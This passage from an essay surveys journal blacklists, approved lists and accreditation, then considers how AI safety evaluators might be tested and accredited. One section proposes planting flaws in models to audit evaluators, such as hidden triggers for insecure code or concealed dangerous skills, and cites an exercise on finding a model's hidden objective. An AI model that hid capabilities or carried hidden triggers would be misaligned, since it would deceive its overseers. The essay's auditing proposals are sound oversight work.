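The 62% also counts every publisher equally, regardless of how many papers it published. Bohannon considered this the most legitimate criticism and accepted that weighting the results by output might lower the figure. He had also excluded the few publishers that charged on submission, so his data cannot show whether submission fees, which journals collect whether they accept or reject a paper, make journals stricter.

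Two Hindawi journals rejected the paper, and a Hindawi executive told Bohannon it was a relief to know the system was working. Fraud later overran Hindawi through special issues, but the test result was not necessarily wrong, because it showed only how two journals handled a stranger's manuscript through their ordinary process.

The publishers that failed the test suffered little. A month after publication, Bohannon knew of only one journal that had definitely closed. A trade association of open-access publishers expelled two members and put Sage under review for six months, and the DOAJ removed 114 journals. Bohannon had expected lawsuits, and his first editor at *Science* had been too nervous about them to run the project, but none had come in that first month. He had checked everything with a lawyer, and *Science* had published the papers and correspondence online.

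### Beall's List

Beall worked at the University of Colorado Denver and ran his blacklist from January 2012 to January 2017. He listed publishers and individual journals that he considered "potential, possible, or probable" predators. His criteria ranged from undisclosed fees and vague editorial arrangements to poor English, and critics complained that they favoured American publishers. Bohannon's results suggest that Beall was good at finding publishers with weak quality control. But 18% of the listed publishers that reached a decision rejected the paper, and a blacklist seriously harms a publisher that doesn't belong on it.

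Beall published his general criteria but often kept his reasons for a particular listing private, because they came from researchers who feared retaliation. This protected his sources, but neither the publisher nor anyone else could check his reasons. LSE Impact Blog's *Blacklists are technically infeasible, practically unreliable and unethical. Period* (2017) cites work by Walt Crawford, who went through the list and found proper documentation for only a small share of it. Beall did not really dispute that the list was a matter of judgement. "I made the decisions," he says in The Chronicle of Higher Education's *Why Beall’s blacklist of predatory journals died*.

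Beall did allow appeals, though people often say he did not. In February 2013, about two weeks after news broke that a Canadian publisher was threatening to sue him, he announced an appeals board. Only four people applied to join, and he accepted them all. Hughes, who served on the board, writes in *Peer-reviewing the Publishers* that it received nineteen appeals by 2016. Members saw the publisher's case and some of Beall's evidence, looked at the journals for themselves and advised him to keep or remove the listing. The publishers did not know who the members were.

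It was a weak form of appeal, because Beall chose the members, selected the documents they saw and made the final decision. Some publishers said he left their appeals unanswered for months. Hughes once recommended keeping a publisher on the list "pending further information", and later admitted that the publisher was right to call this a presumption of guilt. When the publisher appealed again, two members wanted to clear it, one wanted to list only its worst journal, and one wanted no change. Hughes concedes that the judgements were subjective, but thinks they were no more subjective than those of ordinary peer reviewers.

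Some publishers on the list were obvious frauds with little standing to complain. The disputes involved large publishers that did carry out peer review. In October 2015 Beall added Frontiers, citing "wide disapproval from scientists". Researchers had complained to him about shallow reviews, and one Frontiers journal had published a paper questioning whether HIV causes AIDS. But other scientists defended the company. The trade association, which had expelled two members after Bohannon's test, investigated Frontiers and found that it met the membership criteria.

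That December, Frontiers' executive editor, Frederick Fenter, flew from Switzerland to Denver to urge the university's leaders to punish Beall. About a year later, after more pressure, the university opened a research misconduct case that could have led to Beall's dismissal even though he had tenure. He took the list down almost immediately. The case ended after seven months with "no findings".

In *What I learned from predatory publishers*, Beall says he closed the list under "intense pressure" from his employer and in fear for his job. According to Times Higher Education, the university disputes this and says it had defended his work for years. Both accounts could be true, since Beall describes publishers flooding senior officials with letters and e-mails until silencing him became the easiest way to stop them. The investigation alone was enough, whether or not Frontiers won.

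The risk extended to people who used the list. In 2021 the journal *Scientometrics* published a study of predatory journals that relied on Beall's data, and Fenter demanded its retraction. The journal gave in and retracted the study over the authors' objections, as Retraction Watch's *Authors object after Springer Nature journal cedes to publisher Frontiers' demand* (2021) reports. Fenter's criticism that the list was biased and unvalidated was scientifically fair, but Frontiers had still secured the retraction of a study that counted it among suspect publishers.

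### The successors

Three kinds of blacklist followed, and they differ mainly in who is exposed to this pressure and who pays for the work.

| List | Who runs it | Who pays | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beall's List (2012–2017) | One librarian | Nobody; largely his own time | Advisory board from 2013, but Beall decided |
| Anonymous copy of Beall's List | An unnamed academic | Nobody | At the keeper's discretion |
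| Cabells' Predatory Reports | A for-profit company | Subscribing institutions | One per journal per year |
| Early Warning List | The Chinese Academy of Sciences' library | The Chinese state | Publishers can respond to a draft |

The anonymous copy appeared soon after the original closed. Its keeper, who identified himself only as a postdoctoral researcher at a European university, told the *Chronicle* that he feared threats like those Beall had faced. He also expected the list to lose its value because he and his helpers had so little time for it. Anonymity protects the keeper from an employer or a lawyer, but it prevents readers from checking whether he has a grudge or a stake in a rival publisher.

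Cabells, an American company that already sold a list of approved journals, launched its blacklist in June 2017. It had hoped to offer the blacklist free but could not afford to, because it had to pay staff for work that Beall had often done himself at four in the morning. The Scholarly Kitchen (2017) welcomed the published criteria and the appeals policy but thought the product needed a lot of work. The Scholarly Kitchen (2019) found it much improved. Cabells judged Frontiers more cautiously than Beall had, and put it on neither list.

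Funding a blacklist by subscription keeps journals' money out of the process, since the subscribers are universities that want warnings, but it may create a mild incentive to make the list longer. Research Information's *Cabells’ Predatory Reports database passes 20,000-journal milestone* (2026) gives a total of 20,274 journals in January 2026. However, ECOOM, a Belgian research-monitoring centre, found multiple duplicates in the September 2024 version, so the total overstates the coverage somewhat. The paywall also makes the list harder for outsiders to correct.

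China's Early Warning List has had the most visible effect on journals' income. Liying Yang, who manages it, explained its methods in *An Interview with Prof. Dr. Liying Yang* (Miskin, 2023). Yang said Beall's list was of little use in China because Chinese researchers want to publish in journals that the main indexes cover, and most of the journals on Beall's list were not indexed there. Her team instead looks for indexed journals with signs of paper-mill activity, a sharp fall in impact, or an unreasonable author fee. The team judges the fee by a formula that allows journals that reject more papers to charge more, as they must to break even on author fees.

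The first edition, published on the last day of 2020, named 65 journals. Publishers protested, and the team began sending them a draft with the supporting statistics before release. One journal stayed off the next list by showing that its sudden growth came from a backlog of accepted papers left by a merger. This procedure is better than Beall's because the publisher sees the evidence before any harm is done, but it also gives publishers a chance to lobby in private. By 2023 the list was down to 28 titles. A reader commenting on the interview quoted a complaint from Dorothy Bishop's blog that several Hindawi journals had come off it that January. Wiley had already begun retracting Hindawi papers in bulk by then.

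According to Caixin Global's *The Chinese Scholars Taking On Fraud in Academic Journals* (2023), a single warning can cost a journal 70 million yuan ($10.1 million) a year. The list has this effect because universities act on it. The early editions had three levels of risk, but most universities told researchers to avoid every listed journal. Readers likewise treated Beall's separate "watchlist" of doubtful cases as part of his main list. The Chinese team dropped the levels in 2025, according to Library Learning Space (2025). The targets listed in the same announcement are misconduct, such as citation manipulation and paper mills, and conduct that hinders the spread of a particular country's research or wastes publishing funds. The second aim is legitimate for a public body that pays a lot of author fees, but it has more to do with China's interests than with whether a journal reviews its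 papers.

China also has a confidential warning list, run by a different state institute, according to STM's *Report on China’s OA Journal and Early Warning Lists* (2025). Keeping the list confidential lets the institute avoid public disputes with publishers, but a journal can hardly contest a listing it doesn't know about.

### What the lists measure

Strinzel, Severin and colleagues (2019), in *Blacklists and Whitelists To Tackle Predatory Publishing*, compared two blacklists (Cabells' and the updated copy of Beall's) with two approved lists (Cabells' and the DOAJ). They downloaded all four in December 2018, matched journal and publisher names by computer, and checked likely matches by hand.

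The two blacklists had only 234 journals in common, out of 1,404 on Beall's and 10,671 on Cabells'. Much of the difference comes from the way Beall organised his list. His journal list covered only titles that did not belong to a listed publisher, so it left out most of the suspect journals, which he covered by listing their publishers. Comparing publishers is therefore fairer, and 296 of the 473 publishers on Cabells' list (63%) were also on Beall's. Strinzel and colleagues suspect that Cabells used Beall's list as a source, in which case the agreement is not independent confirmation.

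Some journals were on a blacklist and an approved list at once. Strinzel and colleagues first counted 72, nearly all of them in the DOAJ. Cabells then told them that its 2018 data contained errors, and a corrected version had 347 fewer journals. Their *Correction* (2022) lowers the count to 61. They could not repeat the study with newer data because the price had risen tenfold.

The 61 journals are a tiny share of the more than 20,000 on these lists. Some were probably honest journals that had been wrongly blacklisted, and others bad journals that had fooled the DOAJ. *International Archives of Medicine*, which was on both blacklists and in the DOAJ, looks like one of the bad ones. In 2015 it accepted another of Bohannon's deliberately weak papers without review or revisions and published it after receiving €600, according to *Scientific Hoaxes and the Predatory Paradox*.

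Strinzel and colleagues also sorted the lists' 198 criteria by how hard they were to check. Someone could verify 88% of the criteria about journals' policies from one source without judgement, for example by looking for author guidelines on a website. Of the criteria about peer review, 30% could be verified this way and 57% required a subjective decision. All four lists tended to favour criteria that were easy to verify. A dishonest journal can therefore satisfy much of a checklist by copying a good journal's website, and an honest journal with little money can fail it.

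### A classifier trained on past removals

In 2025, Zhuang, Liang and Acuña published a machine-learning tool in *Science Advances* that looks for questionable journals using both their websites and their publication records. They trained it on 12,869 journals in the DOAJ and 2,536 that the DOAJ had removed for questionable practices. On the website, it checks, among other things, whether the editorial board's members appear in databases of researchers. The publication records showed that questionable journals published unusually many articles, and that their authors cited themselves more and listed more affiliations. These patterns are harder to fake than a policy page. According to University of Colorado Boulder's *New AI tool identifies 1,000 'questionable' scientific journals* (2025), Acuña hoped the tool would help with what he called "whack-a-mole", in which a company that gets caught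 puts up a new website under a new name.

The researchers then used the tool to screen 15,191 open-access journals, and it flagged 1,437. Based on human experts' review of a subset, the researchers estimated that 1,092 of the flagged journals were questionable and 345 were not. The tool also missed about 1,780 questionable journals, according to Physics World's *Artificial intelligence could help detect ‘predatory’ journals*.

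Acuña told Beadle, in *AI Helps Spot 1,000 “Questionable” Journals*, that the false-positive rate was about 24%. He meant that 24% of the flagged journals were fine (345 of 1,437). Statisticians normally use the term for the share of sound journals that a test wrongly flags, which here is only about 3% (345 of roughly 12,300). A reader deciding whether to trust a flag still needs the 24% figure. The tool caught only 38% of the questionable journals (1,092 of about 2,870). Users can lower the threshold to catch more, but they will also get more false alarms.

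Nobody should use this tool as an automatic blacklist, and Acuña agrees that people should make the final decision. He sells access to it through his own company, which he disclosed in the paper. The tool learned from the DOAJ's past decisions, so it probably misses some of the same problems the DOAJ missed. Forty-five percent of the DOAJ publishers that reached a decision in Bohannon's test failed it. Jennifer Byrne, who investigates research fraud at the University of Sydney, told Lius in *AI Helps Flag Potentially Problematic Journals for the First Time* that the tool was useful but that she worried much more about journals from reputable publishers that "look okay".

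### The case against OMICS

OMICS, an Indian company with hundreds of journals, had once threatened to sue Beall for $1 billion. In August 2016 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers from deceptive business practices, sued OMICS. As Hughes summarises the complaint, the FTC accused the company of misrepresenting its journals and conferences and failing to disclose its publishing fees. The alleged misrepresentations about journals concerned peer review, editorial boards, impact factors and indexing.

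This is close to the part of the predatory-journal definition that concerns false or misleading information, and it made the FTC's task manageable. The agency had to show only that OMICS had told authors things that were untrue, not that the published papers were bad science. In March 2019 a federal court in Nevada ruled for the FTC, barred OMICS from making such claims and ordered it to pay about $50 million. Newsjunkie's *Beall's List of Potential Predatory Journals and Publishers* presents the penalty as a vindication of Beall. It did vindicate him on OMICS, but it has no bearing on whether he was right about Frontiers, and it came two years after he had given up.

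The judgment put the deception on the public record, so a university can now warn its staff about OMICS at little legal risk. It did much less to stop the business, because OMICS operates from Hyderabad, where an American regulator has few means of collecting money or enforcing an order. The charges had not made the company's journals easy to recognise either. In December 2018, more than two years after the FTC sued, Strinzel and colleagues found an OMICS imprint called Insight Medical Publishing on both blacklists and in the DOAJ.

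Consumer law also protects only customers who were deceived. That includes an author who thought he was paying for peer review, but not an author who wanted an easy publication, or a reader who later trusts the paper but bought nothing from the publisher.

### Testing an AI evaluator with a planted flaw

Someone could test an AI evaluator much as Bohannon tested journals, by giving it a model with a known defect. The defect might be a hidden trigger that makes the model write insecure code, or a dangerous skill it has learned to conceal. Anthropic tried something like this in 2025, when it trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three succeeded, and the one that failed had the least access to the model.

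The volunteers in that exercise knew there was something to find. A secret test of an evaluator's everyday work would be harder to arrange. Bohannon could write a fake paper himself, but only a handful of companies can produce a convincing frontier model. A tester could alter a model with downloadable weights and submit it in the name of an invented start-up, which might be enough to expose a sham certifier. Testing an evaluator that works only with the leading developers would require one of those developers to take part.

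An auditor who reviews documents would be easier to test. A tester could take a real safety argument, introduce an error into one step or alter a table of results, and see whether the auditor noticed. This is much closer to Bohannon's method and almost as cheap.

The tester would also need to know that the flaw could be found. Bohannon relied on Harvard biologists to check this. For AI, the tester could first give the model to a separate team with the same time and access as the evaluator, and discard any flaw that the team could not find. Otherwise the evaluator might fail mainly because of the limits of the science.

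A test with a single planted flaw would reveal little about an evaluator. Suppose a good evaluator finds 90% of planted flaws and a careless one finds 50%. With one flaw, the careless evaluator passes half the time. With ten flaws and a pass mark of eight, the good evaluator passes about 93% of the time and the careless one about 5%. This assumes that finding one flaw does not make the others easier to find, which is optimistic if they are all in the same model. Even so, planting many small flaws is probably better than planting one large one. Bohannon could send just one paper to each journal because he was measuring a whole industry. There are only a few AI evaluators, so the tester needs a reliable result for each.

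Leniency is harder to test. An evaluator has no reason to be lenient with an unknown start-up that it will never hear from again, so it could pass the test and still soften its reports for a client worth $1 million a year. A better design would send similar flawed models to the same evaluator under two names, one of them an important client's, and compare the reports. The tester should also see the evaluator's working notes, because only they would show whether a flaw missing from the published report had been overlooked or left out. Journals accepted sixteen of Bohannon's papers after reviewers had spotted the problems, and an evaluator might likewise leave out a flaw that its staff had found.

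These tests would require the cooperation of a developer, which might try to embarrass an evaluator that had criticised it or plant easy-to-find flaws for one it liked. An outside body such as a regulator would therefore have to choose the flaws and keep the answers. Bohannon noted that he had wasted few reviewers' hours because so few journals had reviewed the paper, but a secret test could occupy several of the field's best people for weeks. Evaluators could agree in advance to one unannounced test a year, paid for by someone else. Their agreement would also remove most of the ethical objection to deceiving them.

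### Who would publish a blacklist of evaluators?

Beall was a salaried employee with no legal budget, and the complaint that succeeded was made to his employer. Anyone who blacklisted AI evaluators would be in a similar position but face richer opponents. Accenture could afford a long lawsuit, and so could the developers whose safety claims depend on the evaluators they hire. The people best able to judge an evaluator mostly work for other evaluators, for developers or for organisations with the same few donors. A lone critic in that group would risk losing funding and future jobs, and a rival evaluator would look self-interested even if its criticism was right.

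Beall's successors would not solve this. Cabells can pay its staff because many universities need to check thousands of journals, but nobody would subscribe to learn the names of five evaluators. In this field, a few details might identify the writer of an anonymous list, and its claims would be hard to check because so much of the evidence is confidential. A government body could afford the work and withstand a lawsuit, as the Chinese Academy of Sciences has with its list. It would need safeguards against favouring its own country's companies, and should copy the Chinese practice of showing those named the draft and the evidence.

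Publishing test results seems safer and more useful than publishing a list of names. Bohannon accused 157 publishers of failing to do their job, and a month later he had faced no lawsuit. Beall called publishers predatory, often on evidence he could not disclose, and spent much of five years under threat. Luck and the backing of *Science* probably account for some of the difference. But readers can check a statement like "this evaluator missed seven of ten planted flaws", and a court can assess it. Such a statement also avoids the all-or-nothing effect that turned Beall's watchlist and China's risk levels into blacklists.

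Because the field is small, a new evaluator that suddenly won work from a leading developer would attract attention. A sham evaluator would therefore find it harder to hide under a new name than a sham journal, which can disappear among thousands of others.

Even an accurate blacklist helps only people who want to avoid the names on it. Many authors in questionable journals know what they are buying and could use a blacklist as a directory. A developer looking for an easy assessment could use a blacklist of evaluators the same way, and published scores from planted-flaw tests would be an even better guide to leniency. The Chinese list avoids this problem because the universities that judge researchers refuse to accept the journals on it. Funders can also refuse to pay. *Chinese Academy of Sciences to Stop Paying Publication Fees* (Zhang, 2026) reports that in February 2026 researchers at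 the academy said it planned to stop paying author fees to more than 30 journals, including the prestigious *Nature Communications*. A warning about an AI evaluator would have a similar effect if a regulator or an insurer rejected the evaluator's reports, but a developer that wanted leniency could ignore a warning that only hurt the evaluator's reputation among researchers.

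## Approved lists and accreditation

An approved list puts the burden of proof on the journal. Its keeper can leave out any journal that has not shown it meets the criteria, whereas anyone who blacklists a journal has to defend the accusation, as Beall discovered. Accreditation applies the same idea to evaluators. An outside body formally recognises an evaluator as competent and independent, and can later withdraw that recognition.

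### How the DOAJ chooses journals

The DOAJ is the best-known approved list of open-access journals. Its managing director describes the review process in *Collective action to sustain open infrastructure* (Ball, 2026). A triage team first checks each application. A member of staff or one of more than 100 volunteers then reviews the journal, and a managing editor makes the decision and sends feedback. The criteria cover peer review, copyright, licensing and openness about how the journal is run. In 2025 the DOAJ received almost 8,900 applications and accepted about a quarter. According to *DOAJ's Role in Supporting Trust in Scholarly Journals* (Shen and Ball, 2024), many rejected journals make the suggested changes and apply again, and any of them can appeal to a committee.

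The DOAJ can also remove a journal after listing it. It carried out 401 investigations in 2025, and 71% led to exclusion for one to three years. Six people spent a little over 730 hours on these investigations, or less than two hours per case. That is long enough to find out whether an editorial board exists, but probably not to uncover a ring of editors like the one at *PLOS ONE*. Staff also reviewed the 3,000 journals that had been listed longest. The directory now contains more than 22,800 journals, so reviewing them all at that pace would take over seven years.

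### The 2016 clean-up

The DOAJ used to be much easier to join. When it started in 2003, it aimed only to help people find open-access journals, and its application form had seven questions, according to SPARC's *Directory of Open Access Journals Introduces New Standards* (2015). Shen and Ball, who work for the DOAJ, admit that these criteria could not keep out deceptive journals. About 900 DOAJ titles were also on Beall's list, according to a count cited in *DOAJ takes steps to keep predatory publishers at bay*. Beall's judgement was disputed, but Bohannon's test also exposed weak journals in the directory.

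In December 2012, ten months before Bohannon published his results, the DOAJ announced that every listed journal would have to reapply. The new form had about 50 questions. The DOAJ postponed the deadline to April 2016, and on 9 May it removed the journals that had not responded. Frantsvåg (2019), in *The DOAJ Spring Cleaning 2016 and What Was Removed*, compared copies of the list from just before and just after the removal and found that the DOAJ had removed 2,859 of its 11,644 journals, almost a quarter.

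The Directory of Open Access Journals (DOAJ) received 6,359 reapplications. It accepted 4,031 of them (Price, *Directory of Open Access Journals (DOAJ) Shares Some 2017 Highlights*, 2018) and rejected 2,058 (Frantsvåg). By the end of the project in December 2017, the DOAJ had dropped more than 40% of its journals (ISSN International Centre, *The DOAJ re-applications project is officially complete*, 2017).

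Nobody had assessed the journals removed in May for failing to reapply, though people often describe the removals as a purge of bad journals. The removed journals typically had small publishers. Publishers with a single journal collectively lost nearly a third of their titles, while those with more than 50 lost hardly any, and MDPI and Elsevier lost none. Duke University's law school lost all five of its journals. Of the removed journals with fee information, 677 charged authors and 2,156 did not, so most had no acceptances to sell.

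The DOAJ had emailed each journal's contact at least four times, according to the library news site infoDOCKET, but small publishers were the most likely to have left an old address on file. Frantsvåg, who sat on the DOAJ's advisory board, thinks most of the removed journals that were still publishing deserved to be listed, since about two-thirds of the journals that reapplied got in. This is probably too generous, because a journal that expected to fail had less reason to answer 50 questions. Still, the DOAJ clearly removed many honest journals along with the bad ones.

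### Who pays for the DOAJ

The DOAJ does not charge journals for evaluation, but publishers can donate. Price (2018), in *DOAJ (Directory of Open Access Journals), Independence and the Importance Of Impartiality*, quotes the DOAJ's statement that publishers supplied 40% of its income in 2017. By 2025, publishers and aggregators (companies that redistribute journal data) supplied 26%, while libraries and other institutions supplied 71%. If the DOAJ removed many of a large publisher's journals from its list, the publisher could stop donating, but the DOAJ would still have most of its income.

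That income has grown quickly, from £176,000 in 2013 to £1.34 million in 2024, according to IS4OA's *DOAJ income and expenses 2013-2023* (2025), the accounts of the company that ran the directory. It is still small for the amount of work involved. In 2025 the DOAJ received just over €1.5 million, or about €170 for each application, and that money also had to cover investigations and the website. Ball describes this as a collective action problem, because everyone benefits from the list whether or not they pay for it, and she worries about cuts to library budgets. Money from the people who rely on a verdict is less likely to bias it, but may not be enough to fund a thorough review.

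### A trade association that judges its members

The Open Access Scholarly Publishers Association (OASPA) charges annual dues to the publishers it approves. OASPA's *Membership Fees* lists 2026 dues of €430 for a small publisher and €10,749 for one with revenue above €100 million. Expelling one very large publisher would therefore cost OASPA as much in dues as expelling 25 small ones.

OASPA's procedures, set out in its *Applications, Complaints and Investigations*, depend heavily on the board. At least two members of its membership committee screen each applicant, mainly by examining the publisher's website. A member has 14 days to respond to a complaint. OASPA can then close the case, terminate the membership or mark the publisher as "under review", usually for six months. Appeals go to the full board, which also approved the original sanction. Board members must withdraw from cases about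 their own organisations, and the current committee includes nobody from a large commercial publisher. But OASPA keeps the details of its investigations confidential, so outsiders cannot check whether it treats large and small members alike.

OASPA at first criticised the method of Bohannon's test, with some justice, because he had not chosen the journals at random. It later issued a statement expelling two members that had accepted his paper, Hikari and Dove Medical Press, but told them they could reapply after a year. *Open Access Scholarly Publishers Association Terminates Three Memberships* (Price, 2013) reproduces the statement, but despite the title, OASPA only put the third member, Sage, under review.

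OASPA said it treated Sage differently because the journal's process was unusual for the company, a detailed technical edit would probably have caught the errors, and Sage had promptly stopped taking submissions and been open about the problem. It also cited Sage's long-standing reputation. Sage's conduct after the test was a fair consideration, but its reputation was a weak reason for leniency, because the test had just given people reason to doubt it. Large firms also tend to have better-known reputations, so leniency based on reputation will usually favour them. None of this shows that Sage's dues affected the decision.

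Expulsion seems to have changed how Dove worked. OASPA readmitted it almost two years later, after Dove had made several improvements, including naming the editors who oversaw each article's evaluation. But authors could still publish with Dove in the meantime, and OASPA membership probably mattered less to hiring committees than an impact factor did.

### The Web of Science removals

Only journals in Web of Science can have an official impact factor. The index belongs to Clarivate, a company that sells access mainly to universities and other research organisations. *Supporting integrity of the scholarly record* (Treadway, 2024) lists 24 quality criteria for entry and four impact criteria for the more prestigious parts of the index. Clarivate periodically re-evaluates the journals it has accepted.

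In March 2023, Clarivate announced the removal of more than 50 journals from Web of Science. A later analysis put the number at 82, according to Times Higher Education's *Nineteen Hindawi journals delisted by Clarivate's Web of Science* (2023). The list included Hindawi titles and two from MDPI, one of which was the *International Journal of Environmental Research and Public Health*. infoDOCKET's *Fast-Growing Open-Access Journals Stripped of Coveted Impact Factors* (2023) reports that this journal had published about 17,000 articles the year before and had an impact factor of 4.614.

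The MDPI journal published about 1,800 papers a month in the three months before March and about 200 a month that summer, 88% below its peak, according to The Scholarly Kitchen's *Reputation and Publication Volume at MDPI and Frontiers* (2023). These figures count published papers, not submissions, so stricter selection could explain some of the fall. But a drop this large within months of the removal suggests that most authors stopped submitting because the journal had lost its impact factor and they could publish elsewhere.

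Clarivate also risked little revenue by being strict. The journal did not pay to be in the index, and universities were unlikely to cancel their subscriptions to the index over its removal. If OASPA had removed a member, it would have lost that member's dues.

The re-evaluations also mattered, because they stopped journals from keeping their place indefinitely on the strength of one good application. According to a notice on Jan Kochanowski University's page *Czasopisma usunięte z Web of Science* (Polish for "journals removed from Web of Science"), Clarivate had assessed more than 500 journals since the start of the year, and it does not tell publishers about a re-evaluation until it is over. Clarivate therefore gives publishers no chance to lobby or correct a mistake beforehand, unlike the keepers of China's Early Warning List. The DOAJ's renewal process was open but put the work on journals,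 which is why it lost so many small ones.

### What approval misses

Clarivate acted late, removing the journals from its index six months after Wiley announced its first bulk retractions of Hindawi papers. Until the removal, the listings gave authors a reason to submit to journals that paper mills had infiltrated.

Lists can also disagree for a long time. Castillo-Nuñez, Minchon-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Editorial Predictors of the Discontinuation of Open Access Scientific Journals in Scopus*, compared the DOAJ with Scopus, an index owned by Elsevier. In June 2025 the DOAJ still listed 58 journals that Scopus had dropped over quality concerns. Scopus may have dropped some of them in error, and the 58 are a small share of the 8,730 journals in the study.

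The same study suggests that a journal's stated policies are a poor guide to whether Scopus will remove it. Plagiarism-detection policies, fee-waiver policies and average turnaround time made no detectable difference to a journal's chance of removal. Scopus had removed 1.6% of journals that charged extra fees on top of the usual article charge, compared with 0.6% of the others. With only 58 removals, the study could easily have missed smaller effects. Its strongest result, that past removal predicts removal, is close to circular, because every journal with a past removal was in the removed group.

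Judging journals on more than paperwork also causes problems. After guest-edited issues became a concern, the DOAJ began excluding journals that published only special issues. This also excluded long-established humanities journals that had always done so, and the DOAJ dropped the restriction after they complained. In Informing Science Institute's *What's Going On with DOAJ*, a publisher says that the DOAJ objected to board members linked to "questionable publishers" but would not name those publishers. This is one side of a dispute, and publishing the names would help dishonest journals hide their connections. But a publisher cannot fix the problem without knowing which links the DOAJ objects to, and Beall's targets had the same complaint.

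A journal can also keep its approval after losing the qualities that earned it. The investors who bought *Experimental & Clinical Cardiology* got its impact factor too, and the DOAJ handled 100 transfers of journals between publishers in 2025. Criminals can also take a journal's identity without buying it. They copy its title and registration number, put up a fake website and collect fees from authors who think they have reached the real journal. By April 2025, Retraction Watch's checker covered more than 300 of these hijacked journals, according to its *Weekend reads* (2025). Authors who look up the title on an approved list may find the real journal's entry and trust the fake website because of it.

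An AI evaluator could change just as quickly. Its competence may depend on a dozen specialists, and if a developer hired half of them, the evaluator would still be accredited. An accreditor would need to reassess evaluators whenever they changed owners or lost key staff, as well as on a fixed schedule.

### Who would accredit AI evaluators

Four schemes show how accreditation for AI evaluators might work. Two, from the EU and the international standards bodies, have rules in force, though neither was designed mainly for testing frontier models.

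| Scheme | Who accredits | Who pays the accreditor | How an evaluator loses approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed verification organisations (California's SB 813, 2025 version) | State attorney general | The state, which could recover costs through fees on the organisations | Revocation, or expiry after three years |
| Notified bodies (EU AI Act) | A national authority | Governments, often with fees from applicants | Restriction, suspension or withdrawal |
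| Certifiers of AI management systems (ISO/IEC 42006) | A national accreditation body | Mainly the certifiers, through fees | Suspension, withdrawal or failure to renew |
| Audit oversight board (Raji and colleagues) | The board, or a professional body under its oversight | Not specified | Discipline or loss of credentials |

SB 813, a California bill, would let private organisations certify AI models. In its 2025 version, the attorney general could revoke an organisation's licence if it failed to follow its own plan, lost its independence from the industry or certified a model that later caused significant harm. A developer with a certificate would get some protection in lawsuits over injury or property damage. Later proposals call the certifiers independent verification organisations, the term Kalkar and colleagues use.

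The legal protection would encourage developers to volunteer for assessment, but it would also make a certificate from a lenient organisation valuable. The risk of losing its licence after a disaster only partly discourages an organisation from being lenient, since it may reasonably expect that no disaster will happen while it holds the licence.

Under the EU AI Act of 2024, organisations called notified bodies check certain high-risk AI systems before they go on the market. An authority in each member state approves these bodies, and the European Commission can investigate if it doubts that one is competent. A notified body must be independent of the companies it assesses and cannot sell them consultancy, but those companies pay it and can usually choose which body to use.

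This system will cover little of the risk from frontier models. The Act lets companies assess most stand-alone high-risk systems themselves, with biometrics the main exception. Notified bodies do not assess general-purpose models such as Claude. The Commission's AI Office supervises those models and can appoint independent experts to evaluate them.

The international standards are even further from model testing. ISO/IEC 42001 describes how an organisation should manage its AI work, for example by assigning responsibilities and keeping records of risks. Certifiers audit organisations against it, and ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for those certifiers. National accreditation bodies, such as UKAS in Britain, check the certifiers' files and watch their auditors at work. This is better than relying on a website, but the audits cover management, so a developer could keep excellent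 records of its risk assessments and still release a dangerous model.

Raji and colleagues proposed an audit oversight board in 2022, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which the US created after the accounting fraud at Enron. The board would set standards, monitor auditors and discipline those that broke the rules. It could also forbid auditors from selling other services to the companies they audit. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, had also sold it consulting. A ban on such sales might miss Accenture, whose conflict comes largely from selling Anthropic's products to other companies, so an AI board would need a broader rule.

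Raji and colleagues do not say who would fund their board. The PCAOB gets most of its money from a compulsory levy on listed companies and brokers, so it does not depend on the goodwill of the accounting firms it inspects. A levy on AI developers would likewise keep a board from depending on the evaluators it oversees. Developers would fund the board, but a developer could not stop paying because it disliked a decision.

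The evidence for this model comes mostly from accounting. One study cited by Raji and colleagues found that PCAOB inspections improved audits by driving weaker auditors out of the market. Another found that auditors produced better work when the PCAOB was allowed to inspect them. Inspections also give an accreditor access to the work behind a verdict, which the compilers of journal lists rarely have. Under a confidentiality agreement, an accreditor could examine an AI evaluator's notes and test logs, including evidence the developer had redacted from the public report.

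### Strictness when there are only a few evaluators

Driving out weak auditors is useful when good ones can take over their clients. If only five organisations can assess a frontier model and two lose their accreditation, the other three may not have enough staff to cover the work. A regulator would then have to delay releases, accept unaccredited reports or give the two organisations another chance. Evaluators would know that the last option is the easiest, so they would have less reason to fear losing accreditation.

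The EU has already faced a shortage like this with medical devices. A 2017 regulation made notified bodies, which assess the devices, qualify again under stricter rules. The bodies that qualified lacked the capacity to assess all the devices in time, so in 2023 the EU gave manufacturers of many existing devices until 2027 or 2028 to comply. It kept the stricter standards for the assessors, but patients had to wait longer for the benefit. Frontier developers release models every few months, so a delay of several years would make the requirement almost meaningless.

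The accreditor's finances could make this worse. Suppose it has a budget of $2 million a year, funded equally by five evaluators. Withdrawing one accreditation would lose it $400,000, a fifth of its income. The DOAJ loses no fee when it removes a journal. A national accreditation body that charges fees is also fairly safe from this pressure, because it has many clients in other industries. A new body that accredited only AI evaluators would need public money or a levy to be equally independent.

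Milder penalties would make it easier for an accreditor to act. It could stop an evaluator from taking new clients while it finished existing work, or withdraw approval for one type of test. The PCAOB keeps some of its criticisms of an audit firm's quality controls private if the firm fixes the problems within 12 months. This encourages firms to improve, but a year is too long in AI, where developers might release several new models based on results from the flawed method. Public warnings with short deadlines would suit AI better. The accreditor should also set penalties in advance, so that it could not treat a famous evaluator like Sage and an unknown one like Hikari.

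A government institute such as AISI or CAISI could serve as a backup evaluator. If it could take over urgent assessments, a regulator would no longer have to choose between a bad evaluator and none. The institute would need spare staff and guaranteed access to models, but it has neither the budget nor the legal power to promise these everywhere.

### Keeping the field open to newcomers

Raji and colleagues prefer accreditation by a professional organisation to government licensing, partly because licensing tends to reduce the supply of a service. They review mixed evidence on whether licensing improves quality, including several studies which found that changing the requirements for accountants had no meaningful effect. They also want accreditation to be open to public interest groups, law firms and journalists as well as academics.

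In practice, however, accreditation could amount to licensing. If a law accepted reports only from accredited evaluators, losing accreditation would put an evaluator out of that market just as losing a licence would. The people best qualified to write the criteria work for existing evaluators, and they may sincerely believe that everyone should work as they do. Requiring five years' experience with frontier models, for example, would protect the public from amateurs but also shield METR and a few others from competition.

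Newcomers would face a second obstacle. An evaluator needs access to a developer's models to build a track record, but the developer may want to see a track record before granting access. A public interest group that had criticised the developer could go without access indefinitely.

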